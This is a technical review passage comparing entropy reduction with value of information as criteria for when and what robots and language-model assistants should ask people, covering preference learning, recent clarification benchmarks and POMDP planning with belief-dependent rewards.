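The shelf task required no exploration, and the robot lost more than half its reward when it reduced entropy. In the tiger task, a standard puzzle made harder here by delayed observations, the tiger's position is the only unknown and the outcome depends entirely on it. Total entropy was the better target in that task. The drawer and door results are fairly noisy, with standard errors of up to 1.6 points, but the advantage on the door task is much larger than that.

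### Reward weights that change nothing

In preference learning, θ is usually the whole list of reward weights, as in the 2019 experiments by Bıyık and colleagues. But the robot only needs to behave as the person would like, and many different lists lead to the same behaviour.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever known task reward is added to both. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation.) The paper proves that two reward functions are equivalent exactly when they differ by a constant, such as 5 extra points in every state. It argues that a learner should only have to identify the class of equivalent rewards, since that is enough to act perfectly in new tasks.

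A constant like this cancels out when a person compares two motions of equal length, so no answer depends on it and the information-gain rule does not favor questions about it. The rule wastes questions on differences that affect the person's answers but not what the robot will later do.

For example, a robot might learn someone's preferences in a simulated house with stairs and then work in a flat without any. Suppose it doesn't know whether the person wants it to stay far from people or close to them, or whether they want it to climb stairs quickly or slowly, and that both options are equally likely in each case. Suppose also that answers about stairs are always right, while answers about distance are wrong 10 percent of the time. Asking about stairs then gives the robot 1 bit of information about the weights, while asking about distance gives only 0.53 bits. The robot therefore asks about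 stairs, even though the flat has none.

### Scoring questions by behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences matter. (An *acquisition function* is the score a learner uses to rank possible questions.) The designer supplies an alignment function f(θ, θ′), which is high when two sets of weights agree in the relevant respect. Ideally, the robot would choose the question that best aligns its belief with the person's true weights. It does not know the true weights, so it draws two sets from its updated belief and lets one stand in for the truth:

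score(q) = Σ p(y | q) × average of f(θ, θ′) over pairs drawn from the belief after answer y

For the flat, f could be 0 if the two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour there and −1 if they do not. After the stairs question, the two possible preferred distances are still equally likely, so two random draws disagree half the time and the score is −0.5. After the distance question, one distance has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Two draws then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the score is −0.18. The robot asks about distance because that question has the higher score.

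Drawing new samples for every possible answer to every candidate question would be slow. Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite the score so that one set of samples from the current belief is enough:

score(q) = Σ [average of p(y | θ, q) × p(y | θ′, q) × f(θ, θ′)] ÷ p(y | q)

The sum again runs over the answers. A pair of weights counts heavily when both make an answer likely, because both remain plausible after the person gives that answer.

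Information gain about the weights is a special case. If f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to θ, its average is minus the entropy of that belief, so maximising the score minimises the entropy. Choosing parameter entropy therefore means choosing an f in which every weight matters, regardless of where the robot will work.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. The first checks whether two sets of weights predict the same answers to a list of comparisons. The second compares how the two sets rate a list of motions. The third, EPIC distance, is an existing measure of how far apart two reward functions are, ignoring differences that do not affect the optimal policy. The lists should come from the setting where the robot will work, even if the questions it asks cannot.

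In all three experiments, the learner asked its questions in one setting and used the reward in another. The first was an abstract problem with 15 features, 10 of which had a different distribution in the second setting. In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked about the motions of one model of robot arm to find out where a patient wanted the spoon, then applied the result to another model. In a text task, it compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions to learn what counted as good writing in a philosophy forum. The behaviour-based scores beat information gain about the weights in every experiment, by up to 85 percent.

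These experiments put parameter entropy at a particular disadvantage, because changing the setting makes some weights irrelevant. The answers came from simulated people whose choices agreed with their true reward about 95 percent of the time. Ellis and colleagues also judged the learned rewards by the same kinds of alignment measure that their method optimises, and did not test how well a robot would perform using those rewards. Choosing which measure to optimise was not always straightforward either, because in the text task the version based on predicted answers eventually did better than the version based on ratings, even on the ratings measure.

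### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar change for robots that request demonstrations. The robot chooses a starting situation and an expert shows what to do from there. One version chooses the demonstration with the largest expected information gain about the reward. The other chooses the demonstration that is most informative about the robot's own mistakes. For every state and alternative action, it defines an unknown with three values: the robot's current choice is at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse, or worse by more than a set tolerance.

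In one state of an example from the paper, the robot knows the best action but not whether its reward is 5 or 7. In another, it does not know which of two actions is better. An older criterion, the entropy of the expert's action probabilities, assigns 1 bit to the first state and 0.86 bits to the second, so the robot asks for help in the first state, where it already knows what to do.

Another older criterion uses the entropy of the expert's next action, which differs from the forklift's uncertainty about its own action. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that was impossible to leave. All moves there are equally good, so the expert's next move stays unpredictable however much the robot learns. The criterion kept selecting the jail, so the robot learned nothing useful. Both information-gain methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

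The two information-gain methods performed differently only in some settings. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting squares, the mistake-based method did better than the reward-based one, but only when it weighted each state by how often the robot's policy would visit it. With this weighting, it reached zero regret within 50 requests, meaning that its policy was as good as the optimal one. On an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two methods performed about equally well on both objectives.

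Bajgar and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of requests for the unweighted method. Until the policy is reliable enough, some demonstration must provide a minimum amount of information, and the total entropy to remove is finite, so learning will eventually finish. The limit is extremely loose, however, and doesn't show that learning will finish soon. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, a fairly reliable expert (β = 4), a discount rate of 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations.

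Two papers narrow the target in other ways. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) focuses on which option is better and ignores by how much. For each possible comparison, the learner calculates a confidence interval [L, U] for the difference in reward and scores the comparison by the smaller of −L and U. An interval from −0.5 to 2 scores 0.5, because either option could be better. An interval from 3 to 9 is much wider but scores −3, because the sign of the difference is already clear. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) assumes that people fall into a few broad types and splits θ into the person's type and their exact weights within that type. It defines separate questions for each part and a hybrid that balances the two.

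Entropy over parameters is still used, partly because it doesn't require deciding what the reward will be used for. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested three criteria for choosing questions with five methods of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Only entropy over parameters did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. The rewards learned with the five methods differed in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them for simulated robots and mazes performed about equally well.

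## Information gain compared with the value of an answer

Action entropy keeps a robot from asking about things that do not affect what it does, but it treats all the remaining mistakes as equally serious. The main alternative to entropy reduction scores a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's performance on its task.

### The value of an answer

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in task reward from acting after an answer instead of before it. The idea comes from decision theory, where the standard references are Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

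To calculate it, the robot needs a reward U(θ, a) for each action a and each possible value of θ. If it had to act on its current belief b, it would pick the action with the highest average reward. That average is what the belief is worth:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

An answer y changes the belief to b_y, and a different action may then be best. The value of a question is therefore

value(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

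*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for assistants built on language models. The assistant subtracts the query cost from each question's value and asks the question with the largest result. If no result is positive, the assistant acts instead of asking.

According to the robot's own model, the expected value of an answer is never negative before subtracting any penalty for asking, because the robot could always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway.

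### Where the two measures agree

Information gain is itself a value of information, for one particular task. Suppose the robot fetches nothing and only has to report a probability distribution r over the four mugs. Its reward is log₂ r(θ), the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mug the person meant. If its belief is b, reporting r instead of b changes its average reward by

Σ b(θ) × log₂[r(θ) ÷ b(θ)]

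This is never positive. The natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1, so with natural logarithms the sum is at most Σ (r(θ) − b(θ)), which is zero because both distributions sum to one. The robot therefore does best by reporting b itself, and its average reward is Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), or −H(b). Putting V(b) = −H(b) into the definition of value gives

value(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y | q) × H(b_y) = gain(q)

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves this equality for algorithms that choose which internal computation to run before they return a result. A question to a person has the same structure if it affects the outcome only through the robot's final decision and the cost of asking.

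### Right-or-wrong choices

The equality fails as soon as the robot has to hand over a mug. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right mug and 0 for any other. V(b) is then the probability of the likeliest mug, which is 0.4 for the original belief (A 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2, D 0.1). Truthful answers to four possible questions give these results:

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Information gain (bits) | Chance of the right mug after the answer | Value |
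|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A or D? | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is it A? | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is it B? | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Is it A or B? | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last two questions have the same information gain, because each splits the probability into 0.3 and 0.7. But "Is it A or B?" keeps the two most likely mugs together, so after a "yes" the robot still has to guess between them. The other three questions separate A from B and are equally valuable, although their information gains differ. If the robot can ask only one question, "Is it A or D?" is no better than "Is it B?".

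An answer can also carry information but have no value. Suppose the robot is back in the noisy kitchen, where it mishears one answer in four, and is fetching a mug for the person who nearly always drinks from mug A. Mug A has a probability of 0.85, and the other three have 0.05 each. Asking "Is it A?" has an information gain of 0.10 bits. But a "no" only lowers the probability of A to 0.65, so the robot would fetch A after either answer.

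### The cup and the allergy

When some mistakes matter more than others, the difference between information gain and the value of an answer can be arbitrarily large. Tuisov proves this with an example that can be adapted to a kitchen. A robot is preparing a snack and a drink for a guest. It does not know which of two cups the guest prefers, with each equally likely, or whether the guest has a nut allergy, which has a probability of 0.1. The loss is 0.01 for using the wrong cup and 1 for being wrong about the allergy. The robot has time for one question, and the guest will answer truthfully.

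| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Which cup do you prefer? | 1.00 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Do you have a nut allergy? | 0.47 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A robot that maximises entropy reduction asks about the cup, although that question is worth a twentieth as much. If the loss from choosing the wrong cup were only 0.0001, the ratio would fall to one in 2,000, but the information gains would stay the same. A robot that maximises information gain is therefore not guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best available value.

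Measuring information about a better target does not help here. The cup and the allergy together determine the best action, so both belong in θ, and both would still contribute to the action entropy that the forklift used. The belief does not include how serious each mistake would be.

In the example, serving nuts to an allergic guest and needlessly leaving them out carry the same penalty. If the penalty for needlessly leaving them out were only 0.02, the robot could leave them out without asking, at an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The question would then be worth 0.018 instead of 0.1, but its information gain would still be 0.47 bits.

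### A ceiling on the value

There is still a link between the two measures, in one direction. If no mistake can cost more than L, Tuisov shows that

value(q) ≤ L × √(gain(q) ÷ 2)

with the gain in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). The proof starts from how far an answer can move the belief. Moving a total probability of t from some possibilities to others changes the expected loss of any action by at most L × t, so it changes the loss of the best action by no more than that. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits t to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old beliefs. Averaged over the answers, that divergence is the information gain, and averaging before taking the square root can only make the limit larger.

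The ceiling for the allergy question is 0.40, and the actual value is 0.1. For the cup question, where L is 0.01, the ceiling is 0.006 and the actual value is 0.005. A designer could use the ceiling to discard some questions quickly. If the worst mistake has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of 0.1, no question with less than about 0.03 bits of information gain can be worth asking. The ceiling can't establish that a question with a high gain is worth asking, because the question's value may still be zero.

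### The case for entropy

The best argument for entropy is that designers often cannot supply the rewards needed to calculate the value of information. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no obvious common scale for comparing the time wasted by an overly long answer with the damage of breaking down the wrong door, which may be irreversible. Invented rewards could mislead a robot more than having none.

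But choosing between questions may take only rough numbers. In the kitchen example, the allergy question is worth more as long as the wrong cup is less than a fifth as bad as a mistake about the allergy. A designer can be sure of that without putting a number on how bad an allergic reaction is. Even with entropy, the designer has to set a value per bit, like the 20 seconds per bit used earlier, to decide whether a question is worth the interruption, and it is harder to say what a bit is worth than how bad a wrong cup is.

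Supporters of entropy reduction can also argue that a robot may not know its future tasks. A household robot on its first day might reasonably try to learn about its owner in general. An allergy matters at every meal, so the robot would undervalue learning about it if it considered only today's snack. This is a good reason to count future tasks but a weaker reason to choose questions by entropy reduction, because the robot can average an answer's value over the tasks it expects, as it already does over the mugs.

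If we know nothing about the tasks, few comparisons between questions hold for every task. "Which mug?" is at least as useful as "Is it A?" for any task, because a truthful answer to the first also answers the second. Neither the cup question nor the allergy question answers the other, so which is better depends on the task. Ranking them by entropy anyway amounts to making an assumption about the tasks.

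The formal justification for entropy reduction is Bernardo's 1979 result about reporting a distribution under a logarithmic score. His conclusion follows from his premises, but the premise about the score does not describe the robot's task, which is to fetch something. The result arguably describes part of a robot quite well, since the software that interprets a command often passes a distribution to a separate planner. The planner, however, uses that distribution to decide what to fetch. Under a logarithmic score, giving the true mug a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 3.3 bits to the penalty. If the robot fetches the wrong mug in both cases, the person is equally badly served.

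Entropy also has a more practical advantage in that it rewards partial progress. In the noisy kitchen, one "no" to "Is it A?" was not enough to change which mug the robot fetched. Three in a row would be enough if the hearing errors are independent, because they would reduce the probability of A to 0.17 and raise each of the others to 0.28. A robot that calculates value only one question ahead assigns no value to the first question, so it never reaches the third. The short horizon causes this problem, not the use of value as a criterion, but most practical systems have short horizons.

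### REVOIR and assistance games

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the two criteria in a working assistant. Its method, REVOIR, runs on top of an existing language model and needs no training.

They treat a conversation as an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and an assistant take turns and share the same reward, but only the person knows θ, which here is what they intend by a request. The shared reward is the quality of the final result minus penalties for the messages, such as for the effort of reading a question or writing an answer. An assistant that maximises this reward has reason to find out what the person wants without pestering them.

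Solving the game exactly is far too hard when requests and answers are in ordinary language, so REVOIR looks one step ahead. On each turn it does the following:

1. The language model lists possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The rescaled scores serve as the belief.
2. The model drafts an action and estimates how good its result would be for each intention. The average, minus costs, is the value of acting.
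3. The model drafts several questions. For each question and each intention, it simulates the person's answer, updates the belief, drafts a new action and scores it. The average for the best question, minus the costs of the question and answer, is the value of asking.
4. The assistant asks if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting, and otherwise acts.

The value of acting depends on whether the person can correct a mistake. Suppose the robot with four mugs can ask "Which mug?" for a penalty of 0.15 and will get a truthful answer. If its first delivery is final, acting now is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0.85, so it should ask. If the person can instead send it back for the right mug, for a total penalty of 0.2, acting now is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the robot should fetch A without asking. REVOIR accounts for this by simulating corrections as well as answers.

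Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also turn REVOIR into an information-gain method. They replace the quality of the result with the logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the true intention, set the costs to zero and assume that acting brings no information. The difference in value between asking and acting is then exactly the expected information gain. They used this to build a baseline called REIGN, which has the same belief, candidate questions and message costs as REVOIR but is rewarded for low entropy instead of good results.

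### Results on ambiguous questions

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, contains questions with several reasonable interpretations. "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. GPT-4o-mini both simulated the person and graded each final answer from 0 to 1. Messages incurred no penalty up to a word limit, then a penalty proportional to the excess. In one version of the task the assistant's answer was final, and in the other the simulated person could correct it.

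These results are for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest limits were 100 words for the assistant's messages and 50 for the person's, and the largest were 400 and 200. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The entropy-threshold method uses REVOIR's belief but keeps asking until the entropy is low enough.

| Method | Questions (answer final) | Correctness | Questions and corrections (correction allowed) | Correctness |
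|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, smallest limits | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, smallest limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REIGN, largest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, largest limits | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

When the answer was final, REVOIR was more correct than REIGN at all seven settings of the word limits, by 0.004 to 0.028. These differences are modest, but the usable range is also narrow, since a model that was shown the reference answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619. When the person could correct the answer, neither method was consistently more correct, and REIGN had the best single result, 0.577 with 6.9 questions and corrections.

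The methods differed more in how much they asked. With corrections allowed, REIGN needed 1.6 to 2.7 times as many questions and corrections as REVOIR. When corrections were allowed, REVOIR's total fell at every setting except the smallest, while the totals for all the other interactive methods rose. On a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, when answers were final, the two entropy-based methods came close to REVOIR in correctness, with REIGN slightly ahead, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

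So the value criterion helped here mostly by determining when to stop asking, and less by picking better questions. Part of the benefit may also reflect how the experiment weighed information against words. REIGN's reward is the entropy removed as a fraction of the maximum, and weighing that fraction directly against the penalty for words is an arbitrary choice. A larger penalty would have made REIGN ask less, although REIGN was still slightly less correct at the smallest limits, where both methods asked about two questions.

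REVOIR was not the best method in every comparison. With final answers, a majority vote over 20 ReAct samples reached 0.564, but it used more than three times as much text as any version of REVOIR. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly after some reasoning beat every method that asked questions, because the model listed the actors from several versions of the film and the grader did not penalise length. Similarly, a robot could bring two mugs instead of asking which one the person wants.

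### Results on household tasks

In the second benchmark, ADAPT, an assistant prepares breakfast in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. The person has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the score is the percentage of preferences that the final result satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. The results below are for people whose preferences were not among the examples or training data:

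| Method | Preferences satisfied (%) | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8 | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask questions) | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8 | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Assistant that knows the preferences | 65.5 | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the trained method while asking about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before starting to cook and the other methods could ask as they went. This version of REVOIR tracked the probability of each preference separately. When it instead tracked a handful of complete preference profiles, REVOIR without examples satisfied only 33.0 percent of preferences, less than ReAct. The way the assistant represented its belief therefore mattered at least as much as the rule for asking.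 Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not run REIGN on ADAPT, so the benchmark shows that REVOIR works well but does not show that value is a better criterion than information gain.

### Simulated people

No real person answered a question in either benchmark. To check the simulation, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people from their university read logged CondAmbigQA conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated person in 72 of 89 cases. They agreed in 64 of the 71 cases where the simulated person had accepted the answer, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected the answer.

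The simulated person was therefore harder to please than real readers. In the version with corrections, this probably makes acting early look worse than it is, which would put REVOIR at a disadvantage compared with methods that ask more. People also compared pairs of final answers. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 pairs and agreed with the grader on 41 of the other 57. Differences of one or two hundredths in correctness may be too small for people to notice.

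### A robot that decides whether to ask

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) applies the same kind of rule to a physical robot. A person points and says something like "bring me that bottle". The robot assigns a probability to each candidate object by combining a geometric model of the pointing gesture with a vision-language model's interpretation of the words and scene. The value of executing the command is the probability of the likeliest candidate times the reward for success. The value of asking a question is the average of that value after a "yes" or "no", minus a penalty for asking. The robot asks at most one question, about an attribute such as color or position, and assumes that the answer is truthful.

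In one trial the two leading bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot drops the unlikeliest candidates, keeping at least 90 percent of the probability, and rescales the rest, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. A question that separates the two bottles raises the expected chance of success from 0.57 to 1, so it is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 0.43 of the reward. The robot asked, then planned a successful grasp.

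Clarification raised the rate of successful planning from 83.3 to 91.7 percent over eight tasks with three attempts each. That is two more successes in 24 attempts, too few to measure the benefit precisely. Lu and colleagues did not compare their rule with information gain. When only two candidates remain and the person answers truthfully, both criteria would pick a question that separates the candidates, so the value calculation matters mainly for deciding whether to ask. The calculation also gives every wrong object a reward of zero, so bringing the wrong bottle of medicine would count the same as bringing the wrong bottle of water.

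### Other comparisons from 2026

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the two criteria as guides for training. In its example, an assistant is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the person prefers might reveal a lot about them but cannot affect the choice, whereas asking about a deadline can settle it.

Their method measures a question's value by running the assistant repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. In some runs the assistant asks the question, and in others it continues as it normally would. The difference in average task score is the question's value to that assistant. This value can be negative because the assistant may misuse an answer, whereas the standard definition assumes the best possible use of it. The forklift, similarly, often misunderstood replies to open questions.

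A small model learns to predict these values, and the predictions determine which questions the assistant tries in training. When Huang and colleagues replaced the predicted values with an estimate of information gain, the average score fell in all six settings. Information gain did better than no guidance in four of the six settings, but worse by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecom tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the assistant needed for the task. The people were again simulated. Each method had only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

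Dong and colleagues compare the value rule with a different method, in which an assistant asks questions until its stated confidence passes a threshold. Their tasks include guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. For the same belief and question, the tenfold reward makes the answer ten times as valuable but doesn't change its information gain. The value rule matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the baselines were tuned for each condition and the value rule had no settings to tune.

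It did worse when questions were expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, the total rewards after costs were:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

In the last row, the assistant would have done better to ask nothing. With accurate probabilities, that should not happen on average, because the assistant asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of asking. It probably happened here because the language model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. A value calculation requires a good belief and observation model just as much as an entropy calculation does.

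### When people choose to ask

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied what people do in the robot's position. In their first experiment, 125 participants read about situations such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?". In some cases the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, and in others the customer almost certainly wanted one in particular. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind. Participants chose whether to list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

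Uncertainty made people more likely to ask when the list was long but had no credible effect when it was short. Uncertainty about the customer's wishes changed in the same way in both cases, so a rule based only on entropy would predict the same effect for both lists. The value of an answer, however, depends on the length of the list. Reciting a short list is easy and safe, like leaving out the nuts, so the question has almost no value however uncertain the bartender is.

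Their model of these choices uses *expected regret*, the average amount a person loses by acting now instead of with full information. This equals the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty. In the fitted model, the penalty for reciting a list, as a fraction of the reward for a perfect reply, is 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. With a long list, expected regret is about 0.32 if the bartender is unsure and 0.17 if they are fairly sure. With a short list, it is 0.11 in both cases. The model predicted people's choices significantly better than versions that left out either the penalty or the uncertainty, although it did not reproduce some patterns in the drinks people listed.

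In the second experiment, 118 participants rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction. The stakes ranged from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by about 4 points out of 100, while any uncertainty raised it by about 20. Going from two possible actions to three made no further difference. Because the participants imagined themselves as the ones asking, the experiments do not show which questions they would want a robot to ask them.

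## Entropy as a cost in planning over many steps

In the noisy kitchen, three answers together could change which mug the robot fetched, but a robot looking only one question ahead assigned no value to the first question. A robot that plans several steps ahead avoids this problem. It may not need entropy in its objective, because a good enough planner gathers information whenever doing so improves its performance on the task.

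### Planning with task rewards alone

The standard model for this kind of planning is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the world is in a state s that the robot cannot see directly. The state includes the task variable θ and physical facts such as the robot's position. The robot takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the robot receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). An observation can be a spoken answer, a camera image or anything else the robot senses.

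The robot updates its belief b in two stages. It predicts the new state, then corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule:

predicted belief in s′ = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

new belief in s′ = O(o | s′, a) × predicted belief in s′ ÷ p(o | b, a)

If θ never changes, the first stage leaves the belief about θ as it was. The most reward the robot can expect over n remaining steps is

Vₙ(b) = max over a of [Σ b(s) × r(s, a) + Σ p(o | b, a) × Vₙ₋₁(new belief)]

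This formula has no term for information. Observations matter only because the robot can use them to choose its next action, but that is enough to make it ask questions. Wei (2024) proves in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that a plan that allows for future observations is never worth less than one that ignores them.

In the standard version of the tiger puzzle, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the safe door correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening a door without listening is worth −45 points on average. After one report, the robot is 85 percent sure which door is safe, and opening it is worth −6.5 points. Once one door has three more reports in its favor than the other, the robot is 99.5 percent sure, and opening that door is worth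 9.4 points. Reaching that lead takes 4.2 reports on average, which leaves about 5.2 points after subtracting the points lost by listening, a higher average than waiting for any other lead.

A planner that looks far enough ahead can gather information without being rewarded for it. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026), a planner that looked six steps ahead listened 4.28 times on average and scored 5.15. Adding a reward for information gain made no significant difference (5.23). A planner that looked one step ahead listened once and scored −7.98.

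### Rewards that depend on the belief

In the ordinary model, no choice of reward r(s, a) can penalise uncertainty itself, because the reward for a belief is the average Σ b(s) × r(s, a), which is linear in the probabilities. If certainty about mug A and certainty about mug B both have a penalty of zero, a fifty-fifty belief also has a penalty of zero, although its entropy is one bit.

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, therefore let the reward be any function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the action. A common choice combines the task with a penalty for entropy:

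ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) × r(s, a) − w × H(b)

The weight w is the price of a bit, like the 20 seconds used for the mugs.

Araya-López and colleagues themselves raise the objection that information is "always a means, not an end", so a well-defined problem should need only ordinary rewards. They answer that designers sometimes separate finding information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what the robot will find or how to react. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, add that a decision still follows in such cases, but a person outside the model makes it.

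For a robot that asks about a mug and then fetches it, the better argument for entropy is that it rewards partial progress when a planner's horizon is short, as it usually is because exact planning is intractable for all but the smallest problems. In one of Cooper and Velasquez's tasks, a target is hidden in one of 64 cells. Picking the right cell earns 10 points and picking a wrong one loses 50. Each scan loses 1 point and indicates, with 80 percent accuracy, which half of the cells contains the target. Even three scans raise the chance of picking the right cell only from 1.6 to 6.4 percent. That improves the expected score from the pick by 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3 points lost by scanning, so a planner with a short horizon sees no net gain from starting to scan. With a horizon of two, the ordinary planner found the target 2.5 percent of the time. Adding a reward for information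 gain raised this to 66.5 percent.

### Approximating entropy with tangent planes

Many POMDP planners store the value function as a finite list of planes. They can do this because the expected reward of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, so its graph is a plane. The value function is the highest of these planes at each belief, which makes it convex. Entropy is a curved function of the belief, so when the cost includes it, a finite list of planes can no longer represent the value function exactly.

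Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function is still convex if the reward is convex. Negative entropy is convex, so the result covers the entropy penalty. A tangent plane to a convex surface never rises above it, so the planner can take the tangent planes at a set of beliefs and approximate the surface by the highest plane at each point.

The tangent at a belief r has height Σ b(θ) × log₂ r(θ) at any other belief b. This height is the average logarithmic score for reporting r. Under that score, information gain is also the value of information. Satsangi and colleagues prove more generally that planning with a set of tangents is equivalent to an ordinary POMDP in which the robot also makes a prediction at every step and is rewarded for its accuracy. With two mugs and tangents at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, a correct prediction incurs a penalty of 0.51 bits and an incorrect one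 1.74 bits.

Two tangents approximate entropy crudely, giving 0.51 bits instead of zero when the robot is certain and 1.13 bits instead of one when its belief is fifty-fifty. Araya-López and colleagues ran no experiments, but they show that the error shrinks towards zero as the tangent points become denser, even though the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. They also show that the error in the final value is at most the error per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor applied to each later step.

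Planners that search a tree of possible futures do not need tangents. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) introduces two such planners for belief-dependent rewards and proves that one of them converges. The main difficulty for planners of this kind is the computation needed to calculate entropy at so many beliefs. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2022) reduces this computation by pooling observations in groups of K. It proves that pooling never lowers the expected entropy and raises it by at most log K, which allows the planner to refine the groups until the best action is certain.

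### Rewarding reductions or charging at every step

"Minimising entropy" can mean two things over several steps. A designer can reward each reduction, Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁. Over two steps, the total is (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂), which equals H₀ − H₂ because the middle terms cancel. Over any number of steps, the sum *telescopes* to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Alternatively, the designer can penalise the entropy that remains after every step, and these terms don't cancel.

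| Entropy at start, after step 1, after step 2 (bits) | Total reduction | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first two robots both end up certain, but the first asks a useful question straight away. Rewarding reductions in entropy gives them equal scores, while penalising entropy at every step gives the first a higher score. The penalty at every step also gives the third robot a higher score than the second, even though the third never finds out the answer.

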